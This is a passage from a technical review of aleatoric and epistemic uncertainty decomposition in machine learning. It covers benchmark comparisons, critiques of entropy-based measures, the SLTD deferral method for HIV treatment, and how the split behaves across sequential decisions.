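Paplhám and colleagues made this comparison for fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, SNGP and evidential networks. They used CIFAR-10H, APPA-REAL and the eight datasets just mentioned, which are known together as DCIC and cover subjects from plankton to trees. APPA-REAL is a set of face photographs for which several people guessed each person's age. They ranked the methods by how well the epistemic estimate identified the images with high true regret.

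They then ranked the same methods on three tasks that researchers commonly use as substitutes. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs from a different source than the training data. Active learning means choosing which images to label next. Selective prediction means dropping the most uncertain cases and measuring the loss on the rest. The table gives the correlations between the rankings.

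| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, in two separate training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret and out-of-distribution detection, similar source | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Regret and out-of-distribution detection, very different source | 0.04 | — | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

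DCIC has only one kind of foreign source. The high agreement between training runs means chance can't explain the low figures below it. On CIFAR-10H, how well a method detects foreign images is almost unrelated to how well it finds regret. The ideal detector depends only on how common an input is in each source, not on the outcome, and an unfamiliar-looking scan can be easier to diagnose than a familiar-looking one. A vendor's demonstration that its epistemic score recognises scans from another hospital is useful, but it is poor evidence that the score can explain errors on the buying hospital's own scans.

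Even knowing the true regret did not help active learning on the DCIC datasets, where using it to choose images for labeling did about as well as choosing at random, or worse. A label's value depends on how much it improves predictions for other images, and an odd image with a large error may teach the model little about the rest.

The estimates agree strongly with selective prediction because the true total loss and the true regret rank the images similarly on most of these datasets. A method that ranks images well by one also ranks them well by the other, so those datasets can't show whether splitting the uncertainty is useful. Only Pig and Treeversity#6 had both a clear difference between the two rankings and reasonably stable results.

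On Pig and Treeversity#6, Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs between coverage, loss and regret, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. Their theorem about weighted thresholds implies that a method with two accurate estimates could reach 0 with suitable weights. But the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates typically came only 4% closer to 0 on Pig, and 9% closer on Treeversity#6, than the better estimate alone, leaving shortfalls of 0.40 and 0.28. These gains are, if anything, overstated, because the weights were chosen using the test images. A few methods gained more, up to 22% on Treeversity#6.

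This is the most direct evidence on whether having both estimates improves a deferral rule, but it is limited to only two datasets, neither of which involves predicting a patient's outcome. The reference is also human opinion, which makes sense for the apparent age of a face but less sense for a tumour that every annotator might miss.

### A truth that the researchers wrote themselves

Wizgall and colleagues avoided this dependence on human labels by generating the outcomes for their 13 datasets. They combined the datasets with three families of priors, four kinds of noise and two patterns of data coverage to make 312 regression tasks, and repeated each task ten times for their 17 methods.

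Across methods, the aleatoric estimate's rank correlation with the true noise ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. The epistemic estimate's rank correlation with the expected excess loss of the prediction in use ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. A version of SNGP that also predicts the noise and a variational latent Gaussian process did best on both. Evidential networks were near the bottom, along with DEUP, which trains a model to predict its own errors. The ranking changed little under different priors, so the top methods' results were not due only to a chance match between their assumptions and the data.

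Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible truths more closely than it followed the expected excess loss. The difference between those two targets is the deployment gap, which the spread among a method's own models can't reveal.

Their results show less entanglement than those of Mucsányi and colleagues. The true noise and the true spread had an average correlation of 0.42 in these tasks. An ensemble's two estimates correlated at 0.36, slightly below the true figure, and those of the best SNGP version at 0.46. But for one method, a boosted-tree model with an evidential output, the correlation was 1.00. Its two estimates always rank patients in the same order, so the second adds hardly anything to the first. When the comparison used expected excess loss instead of spread, every listed method's estimates were more strongly correlated than they should be, the ensemble's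 by 0.10. These results all come from tabular data with modest numbers of columns and may not carry over to ImageNet.

The researchers also tested whether methods trained on white wine could detect red wine as out-of-distribution. Across all the wines, the two methods that had best ranked ignorance among white wines gave a red wine a higher epistemic score than a white one about 98% of the time. Plain distance from the training data did equally well. The researchers then compared only wines at equal distance, so that the reds differed in their combinations of properties and not in how extreme they were. The two methods fell to between 53% and 55%, barely better than guessing, while an ensemble reached 67%. A clinical counterpart would be a patient whose test results are each unremarkable but rarely occur together, and the two methods could easily miss that patient.

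Nearly all the evidence so far relies on rank correlation, which ignores the size of the estimates. A method could rank every patient correctly and still report only a tenth of the true epistemic uncertainty. It would pass these tests but mislead anyone who reads the numbers.

### Why the epistemic part comes out small

There is good reason to worry about the size of the ensemble, partly because of arithmetic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a limited number of networks, some combinations of the two values can't occur.

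Suppose an ensemble of five networks predicts, on average, a 2% chance of relapse. The total entropy is 0.141 bits. With unlimited models, all of this could be epistemic, because 2% of them could predict a 100% chance of relapse and the rest 0%. Five networks can't split that way, so part of the entropy must be aleatoric. That part is smallest when as many networks as possible predict either 0% or 100%. Moving any two intermediate predictions apart by equal amounts keeps the average the same and lowers the sum of their entropies, because the entropy curve bends downwards. Repeating this until at most one intermediate prediction remains leaves four networks at 0% and one at 10%, with an aleatoric part of 0.094 bits. So at most about a third of the uncertainty can be epistemic, whatever the networks have learned.

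| Networks | Smallest possible aleatoric part (bits) | Largest possible epistemic share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.121 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.094 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.072 | 49% |
| 50 | 0 | 100% |

Christensen and colleagues prove this for two classes and conjecture a similar boundary for more. Since only one network has nonzero entropy along the boundary, and that entropy is at most 1 bit, the impossible region ends where the aleatoric part reaches $1/N$ bits for $N$ networks, or 0.2 bits for five. The many patients for whom a model's prediction is nearly certain are close to this region, although the patient with 0.53 bits of noise is well outside it.

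A small ensemble also underestimates the epistemic part on average, because its members lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of all the networks one could have trained. For variance, multiplying by 5/4 corrected this. Entropy has no fixed factor, so Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife, which recomputes the total after leaving out each network in turn. With $\bar p$ for the average prediction and $\bar p_{-i}$ for the average without network $i$, the corrected total is

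$$N\,H(\bar p)-\frac{N-1}{N}\sum_i H(\bar p_{-i}).$$

For the five networks at 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.26, the correction raises the total uncertainty from 0.88 to 0.96 bits. The aleatoric part doesn't change, so the epistemic part rises from 0.35 to 0.44 bits. The correction is only approximate with so few networks.

Larger networks make the epistemic part even smaller, a pattern known as epistemic collapse. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, accuracy improved and both parts shrank, but the epistemic part shrank faster, to about 20% of the total in the largest. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the epistemic share again. Christensen and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the arithmetic, which forces the aleatoric part (noise) to exceed the epistemic part (disagreement) when predictions are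 confident, but they don't present this as the only cause. Andreas Kirsch offers another hypothesis, that a large network already averages over many smaller ones inside it, which leaves less for separately trained networks to disagree about.

A shrinking epistemic part may be correct, since a more accurate model may really have less epistemic uncertainty. But the decline is suspicious because other researchers have seen the same thing where training data remained scarce.

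Medical images show the same imbalance. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline lung nodules, tumours behind the nose, and structures in the back of the eye. Four or five specialists had outlined each image, which showed where experts disagreed. The researchers tested 19 workable combinations of four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty and five ways of treating epistemic uncertainty, one of which was to leave it out. In every combination that modelled epistemic uncertainty, its average was less than a fifth of the aleatoric part, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric estimate. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding the two didn't help.

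To test whether the two estimates were separate, Christensen and colleagues checked whether each did better than the other at its intended job. The epistemic estimate was meant to spot altered or foreign images, and the aleatoric estimate to predict where the specialists disagreed. For most combinations each did better at its own job, and ensembles did best overall. They suggest this is because each member of an ensemble trains independently, whereas dropout and SWAG draw all their variants from one training run. The result for specialists' disagreement is fairly direct evidence about noise, but the result for foreign images is weaker evidence about ignorance, given how little the two tasks had in common on CIFAR-10H.

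### Objections to the measures themselves

Even a perfect posterior wouldn't satisfy everyone. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to entropy and mutual information as measures, however well one estimates them. Take someone who knows nothing about a coin and spreads belief evenly over every possible bias. The average entropy over those biases is

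$$-2\int_0^1 p\log_2 p\,dp=\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\approx 0.72\text{ bits},$$

so the formulas classify 0.72 bits as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic. If this person is as ignorant as anyone can be, one would expect the epistemic part to be at its maximum. It reaches that maximum, 1 bit, for someone who knows that both sides of the coin are identical and doesn't know which kind of side they are. That person knows much more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses and not ignorance.

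They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before any data arrive, good measures of total uncertainty and of ignorance should arguably both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting ignorance from the total then leaves nothing for noise, even when the outcome is noisy. On this view, the difference is at best a lower bound on the true noise.

Their experiments support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimates were low even with very little training data, when one would expect them to be high. The aleatoric estimates began high and fell as data were added. Adding data doesn't change the noise in the photographs, so the early aleatoric estimates must have included a good deal of epistemic uncertainty.

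The best reply is that mutual information measures average regret under log loss. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and predicts 50/50 does 0.28 bits worse per toss, on average, than someone who knows its bias. With the coin that has identical sides, the difference is a full bit. The second coin should therefore score higher if the measure is meant to show how much a better model would improve the prediction, which is close to what one wants to know when deciding whether to defer. The objection does succeed against the usual wording, because a low value means that ignorance makes this prediction only slightly worse under this loss, not that the model knows a lot.

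*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further and attributes the problem to the two terms themselves. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the candidate models, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. They have used "epistemic" just as loosely. These quantities can all differ. For the unknown coin, for example, the mutual information of 0.28 bits is an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited tosses would remove. The actual reduction would be zero if the coin is fair and one full bit if it has two heads. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat entanglement as a consequence of estimating from limited data.

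They would replace the split with the more specific question of how much uncertainty should fall after $m$ more cases, given a loss, a learning method and a plan for collecting data. For the unknown coin under squared loss, the expected reduction is $m/(m+2)$ of the epistemic variance, so one toss removes a third of it on average and ten tosses remove five-sixths. This makes "more data would help" a claim that one can check. The plan matters because a hospital that adds patients from only one ward may learn little about the others.

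Their framework keeps a model's uncertainty separate from tests of its accuracy, whereas Alamri and colleagues include accuracy in the decomposition through their bias term. Both approaches need information from outside the model. Choosing a measure that suits the decision determines which quantity to estimate, but the benchmarks suggest that estimating it well is harder.

### What a low epistemic value can mean

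Suppose all five networks share a fault and give a patient a 70% chance of relapse when the true chance is 95%. The screen shows 0.88 bits of noise and no disagreement, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the outcome is hard to predict. The correct figures are 0.29 bits of noise and 0.29 bits of avoidable loss. A colleague with the same records could have made a better prediction, but a doctor who sees this explanation is less likely to consult one.

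If the shared fault makes the networks confident, the system doesn't defer, and nobody sees an explanation at all.

The choice of method can also change the explanation. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes that were increasingly close to square. With an ensemble, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose, as one would expect for a shape between two classes. With a Laplace approximation, most of the added uncertainty was classed as epistemic. Two hospitals with different software could therefore receive opposite explanations of the same borderline case.

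Disagreement between the networks is more informative than agreement. If one network gives a patient a 95% chance of relapse and another gives 25%, at least one is wrong, so there is certainly something the networks haven't learned. If they all give 70%, they could still share a mistake. Counting how many of the patients given 70% relapse can expose it, unless overestimates for some patients cancel out underestimates for others.

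## How has the split been used to explain deferral in a sequence of decisions?

Unlike a relapse prediction, HIV treatment involves a series of decisions over years. Each choice of drugs limits later choices, because a virus that has become resistant to one drug may resist similar drugs too. A system that defers only when the next result looks bad can therefore defer too late. Joshi and colleagues designed Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD) to account for longer-term outcomes, and they split the uncertainty about the patient's outcome to explain its deferrals to clinicians. The method first appeared in a 2021 workshop paper, *Interpretable learning-to-defer for sequential decision-making*, and the final paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023.

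### Treatment as a sequence of decisions

Suppose a patient with HIV visits a clinic today, in six months and in twelve months. At each visit the patient is in one of two states, with the virus either controlled or not. The doctor chooses an action, such as continuing with pills or switching to an injection. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and action. Each visit has a reward, here 1 if the virus is controlled and 0 if it isn't. The value of a policy is the expected sum of rewards from the present visit onwards.

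Suppose control, once lost, never returns. Pills keep the virus controlled with probability 0.9 over the first six months, but only 0.6 over the next six, because the virus evolves. The injection's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8. These dynamics are non-stationary, meaning they change over time.

One can calculate values by starting at the last visit and working backwards. If the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ at visit $t$, its value is

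$$V_t(s)=r(s)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

which is the reward now plus the average value of the states that may follow. This is the Bellman equation. At the last visit, the value is 1 if the virus is controlled. At six months, a patient whose virus is controlled has a value of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 with pills and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 with the injection.

### How SLTD decides

SLTD starts with an already trained target policy, which regulators may not allow a hospital to change. In the example, this policy always continues the pills. The expert policy describes what clinicians do, and here it always switches to the injection. When SLTD defers, the expert policy chooses the action for that visit only, and SLTD decides again at the next visit whether to defer.

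At each visit, SLTD compares letting the target policy act now with letting the expert act now. It can still defer later in either case, so it is choosing between deferring now and waiting at least one more step. Suppose each deferral carries a penalty of 0.1. At six months, deferring has a value of 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, which is more than 1.6, so SLTD will defer then. Today, continuing the pills has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.62, while deferring has a value of 1 + 0.95 × 1.8 − 0.1 = 2.61, so SLTD waits.

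A model that assumed constant dynamics would average the two periods, giving 0.75 for pills and 0.875 for the injection. It would defer at both visits, including today's, when deferring isn't worthwhile.

In practice, the probabilities are unknown, so SLTD estimates them separately for each time step from past patients' records. When there are finitely many states, it uses a Dirichlet distribution, as evidential networks do, but here the counts are actual transitions in the records. The posterior therefore narrows as records accumulate. SLTD then samples $K$ environments from the posterior, each with its own dynamics for every time step. Joshi and colleagues used $K = 200$.

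Working backwards from the last step, SLTD calculates both values for every state in every sampled environment. It defers when

$$P\big(V_{\text{target now}}(s)<V_{\text{expert now}}(s)-c\big)>\tau,$$

where $c$ is the cost of deferring and $\tau$ is a threshold. The share of sampled environments in which deferring wins by more than $c$ serves as the estimate of the probability. Five sampled environments for the visit at six months might look like this:

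| Sampled environment | Control with pills | Control with injection | Advantage of deferring | More than 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | No |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Yes |

The estimated probability is 0.8, so SLTD defers if $\tau$ is 0.4. Joshi and colleagues ended up with thresholds of 0.2 or 0.4, so SLTD could defer even when most sampled environments favoured the target policy.

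### Results on simulated and real patients

Joshi and colleagues first tested SLTD on a simulated chain of eight states with 15 time steps. State 6 has a reward of −5 and every other state has a reward of 1. The target policy favours the worse action in states 2, 3 and 4, where the reward is still 1, so a method can detect the harm only by accounting for later steps. Between steps 5 and 12, the better and worse actions swap and the chance of landing in state 6 increases.

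They also used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which an adolescent's physiology gradually changes into another patient's over 24 hours. The "expert" is a policy that an algorithm learned, with some random actions added, rather than a clinician.

The real data were records of 32,960 people with HIV, covering 14 years on average. In case I, deferring means moving from a learned first-line therapy to the second-line therapy in medical guidelines. In case II, it means moving from a first-line therapy typical for one viral subtype to a therapy that clinicians supplied for another subtype.

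The table gives the average value each method reached, with the share of steps it deferred in brackets. The cost of deferring has not been subtracted from any of the values.

| Method | Chain | Diabetes | HIV, case I | HIV, case II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLTD | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |
| SLTD, constant dynamics | 5.59 (100%) | 34.33 (100%) | 11.02 (63%) | 4.29 (32%) |
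| SLTD, next reward only | 5.58 (100%) | 36.82 (41%) | 9.67 (53%) | 4.59 (34%) |
| Mozannar and Sontag | 6.37 (47%) | −15.16 (1%) | 3.82 (29%) | 4.73 (42%) |
| Madras and colleagues | 5.73 (100%) | 35.39 (33%) | 3.33 (40%) | 4.97 (36%) |
| Target policy alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Expert policy alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |

SLTD had the highest value on every dataset. On the chain, it did much better than the expert policy alone while deferring at only half the steps, because it kept the target policy where that policy was good. On diabetes, looking only at the next reward did about as well, presumably because insulin acts quickly. In HIV case I, SLTD beat the expert policy by barely more than the margin of error, but it deferred at only a third of the steps.

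The comparison somewhat favours SLTD because Joshi and colleagues report each method at its best setting, and SLTD had 66 combinations of cost and threshold to choose from, while the method of Madras and colleagues had 11 settings. But SLTD also had the best trade-off between value and deferral rate when they plotted all the settings. For HIV, nobody knows the true dynamics, so they calculated the values in a model fitted to the records. If that model is wrong, the values may be wrong.

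Estimating the dynamics separately for each step also has a drawback, because each estimate uses fewer records. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021), used a chain with milder changes. There, the variant with constant dynamics did slightly better than SLTD (5.94 against 5.85) because it could pool the records from all the steps.

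### One sampled environment instead of 200

Joshi and colleagues ran SLTD with a single sampled environment to find out how much epistemic uncertainty matters to the deferral rule. On the chain, the value hardly changed, from 8.03 to 8.01. On diabetes, it fell from 36.93 to 36.68, which is within the margin of error, and SLTD deferred at 30% of steps instead of 40%. But on HIV, the value fell from 14.79 to 9.31 in case I and from 8.75 to 6.49 in case II. In case I, this version did far worse than the expert policy alone, even though it deferred at 52% of steps.

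Joshi and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty is low in the simulations and substantial in the HIV data. This seems right, since one draw can do so much worse than 200 only if the draws differ a lot. But the drop probably overstates the benefit of accounting for uncertainty. Someone who ignored uncertainty would normally use the best single estimate of the dynamics, such as the posterior average, whereas this test used one random draw, which may be far from that average. Comparing with the posterior average would separate the harm of ignoring uncertainty from the harm of using a poor estimate.

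### Splitting the outcome after a deferral

When SLTD defers, Joshi and colleagues use the law of total variance to explain the deferral. Let $R$ be the patient's later outcome if the expert acts now and SLTD decides at later steps. Let $\mu$ be the dynamics at the step where SLTD defers. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\mu\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid \mu,s)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\mu\big(\mathbb E[R\mid \mu,s]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

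They call this propagated uncertainty because it carries the uncertainty at the deferral through to the later outcome. Since $\mu$ covers only one step, the aleatoric term includes ignorance about the dynamics of later steps. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, instead condition on the dynamics of the whole process, so all ignorance about those dynamics counts as epistemic.

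The patient at six months has only one step left, so the two definitions agree. After the injection, the chance of control at the last visit is 0.80, 0.85, 0.75, 0.80 or 0.80, depending on the sampled environment. The epistemic part is the variance of these five values, 0.001, and the aleatoric part is the average of $p(1-p)$, 0.159. Less than 1% of the total, 0.16, is epistemic.

If the epistemic part is high, Joshi and colleagues suggest collecting more data or improving the model, and the clinician might consult several experts or try an experimental treatment. If the aleatoric part is high, they say that only "careful interventions" can reduce it. They also call this part "irreducible", which is true only while the treatment plan stays the same, because the variance depends on the plan. For example, a treatment that kept the virus controlled 95% of the time would reduce the aleatoric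 part from 0.159 to 0.0475.

Joshi and colleagues estimated the two parts by following one patient in each simulation until SLTD first deferred, then simulating 10,000 possible continuations. The table includes the results from the 2021 version, which used different settings and also covered a simulation of sepsis in patients with diabetes.

| Version and dataset | Step of deferral | Total variance | Epistemic part | Epistemic share |
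|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, chain | 3 | 26.190 | 0.233 | 0.9% |
| 2022, diabetes | 3 | 3418.17 | 34.160 | 1.0% |
| 2021, chain | 6 | 27.00 | 0.267 | 1.0% |
| 2021, diabetes | 17 | 2921.49 | 35.207 | 1.2% |
| 2021, sepsis | 3 | 1.474 | 0.129 | 8.8% |

The paper's formula defines the outcome as the reward at the final step, but the figures must refer to a sum of rewards, because a single reward on the chain lies between −5 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 9.

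The epistemic share is larger for sepsis, perhaps because the simulation has 720 states and so fewer records for each state. The 2022 paper cites its appendix for additional results, but the appendix has no further decompositions, so there is none for HIV, the only dataset where the number of sampled environments made a large difference. The evidence that epistemic uncertainty is a small part of the total therefore comes entirely from simulations, with one patient for each.

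### Why the decomposition need not explain the deferral

SLTD's rule compares two policies, while the decomposition describes outcomes under only one of them. Suppose new records showed that pills keep the virus controlled 95% of the time in all five sampled environments. SLTD would no longer defer at six months, but the variance after an injection would still be 0.159 plus 0.001, because neither number depends on the pills. A clinician who sees only these two numbers can't tell whether there was a good reason to defer.

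Noise in the outcome doesn't lead to deferral by itself either, because the rule uses expected values, which average over the noise. Suppose a fair coin toss added 10 to the reward at each visit or subtracted 10 from it. The variance would be much higher, but the expected values and the deferrals would stay the same. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless write that high aleatoric uncertainty suggests a highly variable environment, "leading to the lack of confidence in relying on" the target policy. A change in the dynamics can make an outcome both noisier and worse on average, as on the chain when state 6 becomes more likely. In that case SLTD defers because the target policy has become worse on average than the expert policy.

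The probability in the rule, by contrast, reflects only epistemic uncertainty. Within each sampled environment, the advantage of deferring either exceeds $c$ or doesn't, so the probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when the environments differ on this. In the example they split four to one. The advantage of deferring has a variance of 0.01 across the environments, ten times the epistemic variance in the decomposition. Most of the uncertainty relevant to the decision is about how well the pills work, which the decomposition leaves out.

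Epistemic uncertainty can also matter to the decision even when its share is only 1%. On the chain, an epistemic variance of 0.233 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.48 in the expected outcome, while the penalty for deferring was only 0.01. Uncertainty of that size could easily change which policy looks better, unless it affects both policies equally or one is far ahead. The test with one sampled environment suggests that it rarely mattered here. That test is better evidence about the decision than the 1% figure, because it changes the uncertainty that SLTD takes into account and measures the effect on the outcome.

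The 2021 experiments give another reason not to treat the spread of outcomes as the cause of a deferral. Joshi and colleagues measured how much the variance of the total reward increased when they delayed a deferral past the time the method chose. On the chain, the increase tended to be larger for the variant that considers only the next reward than for SLTD. The variant's deferrals therefore seemed to prevent more uncertainty, but it reached a lower value, 4.87 compared with 5.85 for SLTD.

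Joshi and colleagues attribute the large aleatoric part to changing dynamics. This is an interpretation, because the decomposition has no separate term for change. If the chance of control with pills falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on a known schedule, the outcome at 0.6 is noisy because the chance is neither 0 nor 1, and it would be just as noisy if the chance had always been 0.6. Change can add to the noise, and the researchers did make the chain more random over time. Repeating the decomposition with the dynamics fixed as they were at the start could show how much of the variance comes from change.

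No clinician judged whether the two numbers helped. The 2021 version left user studies to future work, and the 2022 version reports none. The HIV results do suggest an explanation that a doctor might find easier to use. Deferral became more likely, and uncertainty rose, when treatment had failed to suppress the virus or the virus had become resistant. Telling a doctor that the virus may have become resistant gives them a reason to change the treatment, which a variance doesn't.

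### Explanations closer to the decision

SLTD already calculates the quantities needed for a more faithful explanation. For the patient at six months, the screen could show that switching to the injection increases the chance of control by 20 percentage points on average, and that the gain exceeds the cost of deferring in 80% of the sampled environments. Both numbers would change if the records on pills changed. If the second number were close to 50%, the clinician would also know that the records aren't enough to determine which policy is better.

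*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) comes close to using the split to explain deferral. Its method follows the physician's policy unless a hypothesis test supports a different action, so the choice depends on uncertainty and can be explained by it. The paper illustrates two decisions about sepsis treatment by plotting the posterior distributions that the test uses. In a common patient state, the standard errors are small enough for the method to depart from the physician's policy even under a strict test.

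In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) also make the recommendation depend on uncertainty, but they do not hand the case over. For each of nine sepsis treatments, they estimate a distribution of outcomes and use an ensemble to measure epistemic uncertainty. They score each treatment by combining its expected outcome with how likely clinicians are to choose it, then subtract a penalty for epistemic uncertainty. The user decides how much weight to give the clinicians' choices. For the patient they examined who died, epistemic uncertainty rose as the patient's health began to deteriorate. They attribute this partly to such states being rare in the training data.

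These methods meet a standard set out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review which argues that uncertainty should determine whether a system makes a recommendation, defers or collects more information. The review criticizes many studies for quantifying uncertainty without specifying what it does. SLTD meets the standard with its 200 sampled environments, but its split of the variance doesn't affect any decision. A sequential system can also defer without a split. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) pass an agent's next action to a larger language model whenever a single uncertainty score is too high.

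The split is better suited to describing a recommendation than a deferral. In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for each dose of fluids and blood-pressure drugs that a system might recommend for sepsis. If epistemic uncertainty is high, they advise clinicians to give the recommendation little weight. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, they advise clinicians to watch the patient's progress especially carefully. Both pieces of advice concern the treatment for which the uncertainty was estimated, so the explanation doesn't need to account for a second policy.

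Festor and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty was lower in states that patients visited more often, as it should be. When they removed most of the training data for the central square of a small simulated grid, the epistemic estimate there rose. But Valdettaro and Faisal found that the method's estimates don't change consistently as data are added, because it leaves out uncertainty about the dynamics.

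## What goes wrong when the split is carried through many steps?

In the two simulations that Joshi and colleagues decomposed in 2022, epistemic uncertainty was about 1% of the variance. That share depends partly on which unknowns one holds fixed when applying the law of total variance, because only the variation due to those unknowns counts as epistemic. In a sequence of decisions, every step has unknowns that one could hold fixed, and the share also depends on whether they are related.

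SLTD holds fixed only the dynamics at the step where it defers, so the term it labels irreducible includes epistemic uncertainty about later steps, which more patient records would reduce.

### Ten steps, three answers

In an invented example, a treatment has ten steps, and each succeeds with the same probability $p$, which is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The outcome is the total number of successes. The variance of $p$ is 0.09, and the noise in one step, $p(1-p)$, is 0.16 for either value.

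Suppose first that the same unknown $p$ applies to all ten steps, as it might if a patient either tolerates a drug or doesn't. The expected total is then 2 or 8, and its variance is 10² × 0.09 = 9. The noise adds 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 to the variance of the total.

Now suppose each step has its own $p$, unrelated to the others. The ten variances add up to 0.9, and the noise is still 1.6. If we hold only the first step's $p$ fixed, as SLTD does, the epistemic part is 0.09 and the rest counts as aleatoric.

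| Unknowns held fixed | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $p$ shared by all steps | 9 | 1.6 | 10.6 | 85% |
| A separate $p$ for each step, all ten | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 36% |
| A separate $p$ for each step, only the first | 0.09 | 2.41 | 2.5 | 3.6% |

With $T$ steps and a shared $p$, the epistemic part is $0.09\,T^2$ and the noise is $0.16\,T$. An error in the shared $p$ pushes every step in the same direction, so the errors add up before squaring, while independent noise partly cancels. The epistemic share rises from 36% for one step to 98% for a hundred. Under the convention in the last row, the share falls from 36% to 0.36%, however little anyone knows about the later steps.

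SLTD estimates the dynamics of each step separately, so its decomposition matches the last row. On the simulated chain, it first deferred at step 3 of 15. If each of the dozen or so remaining steps had contributed as much ignorance as the first, the epistemic share would have been about 11% instead of 0.9%. This is a rough guess, since the steps need not contribute equally, but the reported 0.9% clearly doesn't include all the ignorance about the outcome.

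Joshi and colleagues also replace the distribution over the parameters of the dynamics with a single estimate, and sample environments given that estimate. This has a different effect, because it also removes any doubt about the estimate from the total. In the extreme case, fixing $p$ at its average of 0.5 would give a variance of 2.5, all of it aleatoric, whereas the correct total is 10.6 if $p$ is shared. SLTD doesn't go that far, because its sampled environments still differ from one another.

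The figure is 2.5 again because, for a single patient, ten unrelated unknown probabilities look exactly like ten tosses of a fair coin. Only observing several patients at the same step could reveal the difference. A shared $p$, however, can be inferred from one patient's outcomes. After three successes in a row, the probability that $p$ is 0.8 is 98%, and the epistemic share for the other seven steps has fallen from 80% to 19%. A system that updates its beliefs during treatment could therefore gain by waiting before it defers. SLTD can't, because its posterior comes only from past records.

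### Redrawing the model at every step

The same issue arises when engineers simulate a long sequence with an ensemble. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) describes two ways to do this. The first picks a network at random for every step, and the second keeps the same network for a whole simulated run. The second makes the split possible because engineers can group the runs by network. They take the average variance within groups as the aleatoric part and the variance of the group averages as the epistemic part.

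Suppose an ensemble has two networks, and at each of ten steps one gives an event a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. If each run keeps the same network throughout, the variance of the total number of events is 10.6, of which 9 is epistemic and 1.6 is aleatoric. If the simulation redraws the network at every step, the variance is 2.5, and the runs can't be grouped by network to recover the two parts, because every run mixes both networks.

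Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, give a counterpart from control engineering. Their system keeps 95% of its state at each step and adds noise and an offset $\theta$ of unknown size. In one version $\theta$ is constant, and in the other it takes a new random value at every step. If its variance is $\sigma^2$, its contribution to the variance of the state after $k$ steps is

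$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-0.95^k}{1-0.95}\right)^2\ \text{if constant},\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{1-0.95^{2k}}{1-0.95^2}\ \text{if redrawn}.$$

After ten steps these are $64\sigma^2$ and $6.6\sigma^2$, and in the long run they approach $400\sigma^2$ and $10\sigma^2$. The two versions look identical one step ahead, so the mistake is easy to make. Hewing and colleagues explain that many established methods treat successive predictions as independent, and so treat a constant unknown as noise. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, likewise conclude that earlier work on carrying uncertainty forward wrongly assumed independent states.

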